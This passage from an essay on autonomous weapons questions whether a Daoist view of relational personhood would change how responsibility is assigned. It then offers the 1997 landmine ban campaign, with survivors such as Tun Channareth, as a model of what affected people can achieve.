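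The effect of his third proposal is harder to see. If people exist through their relationships, responsibility for a death might belong to a whole network of designers, officers and officials, but Western writers already defend shared responsibility without Daoism. A philosophical tradition also does not determine a government's policy. China has both Daoist and Confucian traditions, yet its 2022 proposal would ban very few weapons.

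The campaign against landmines is a better guide to what affected people can achieve. Survivors, including the Cambodian Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs, campaigned alongside doctors, lawyers and diplomats. The 1997 treaty banned the mines and also required governments, where able, to help with the care and rehabilitation of victims. Earlier arms treaties had not required this.
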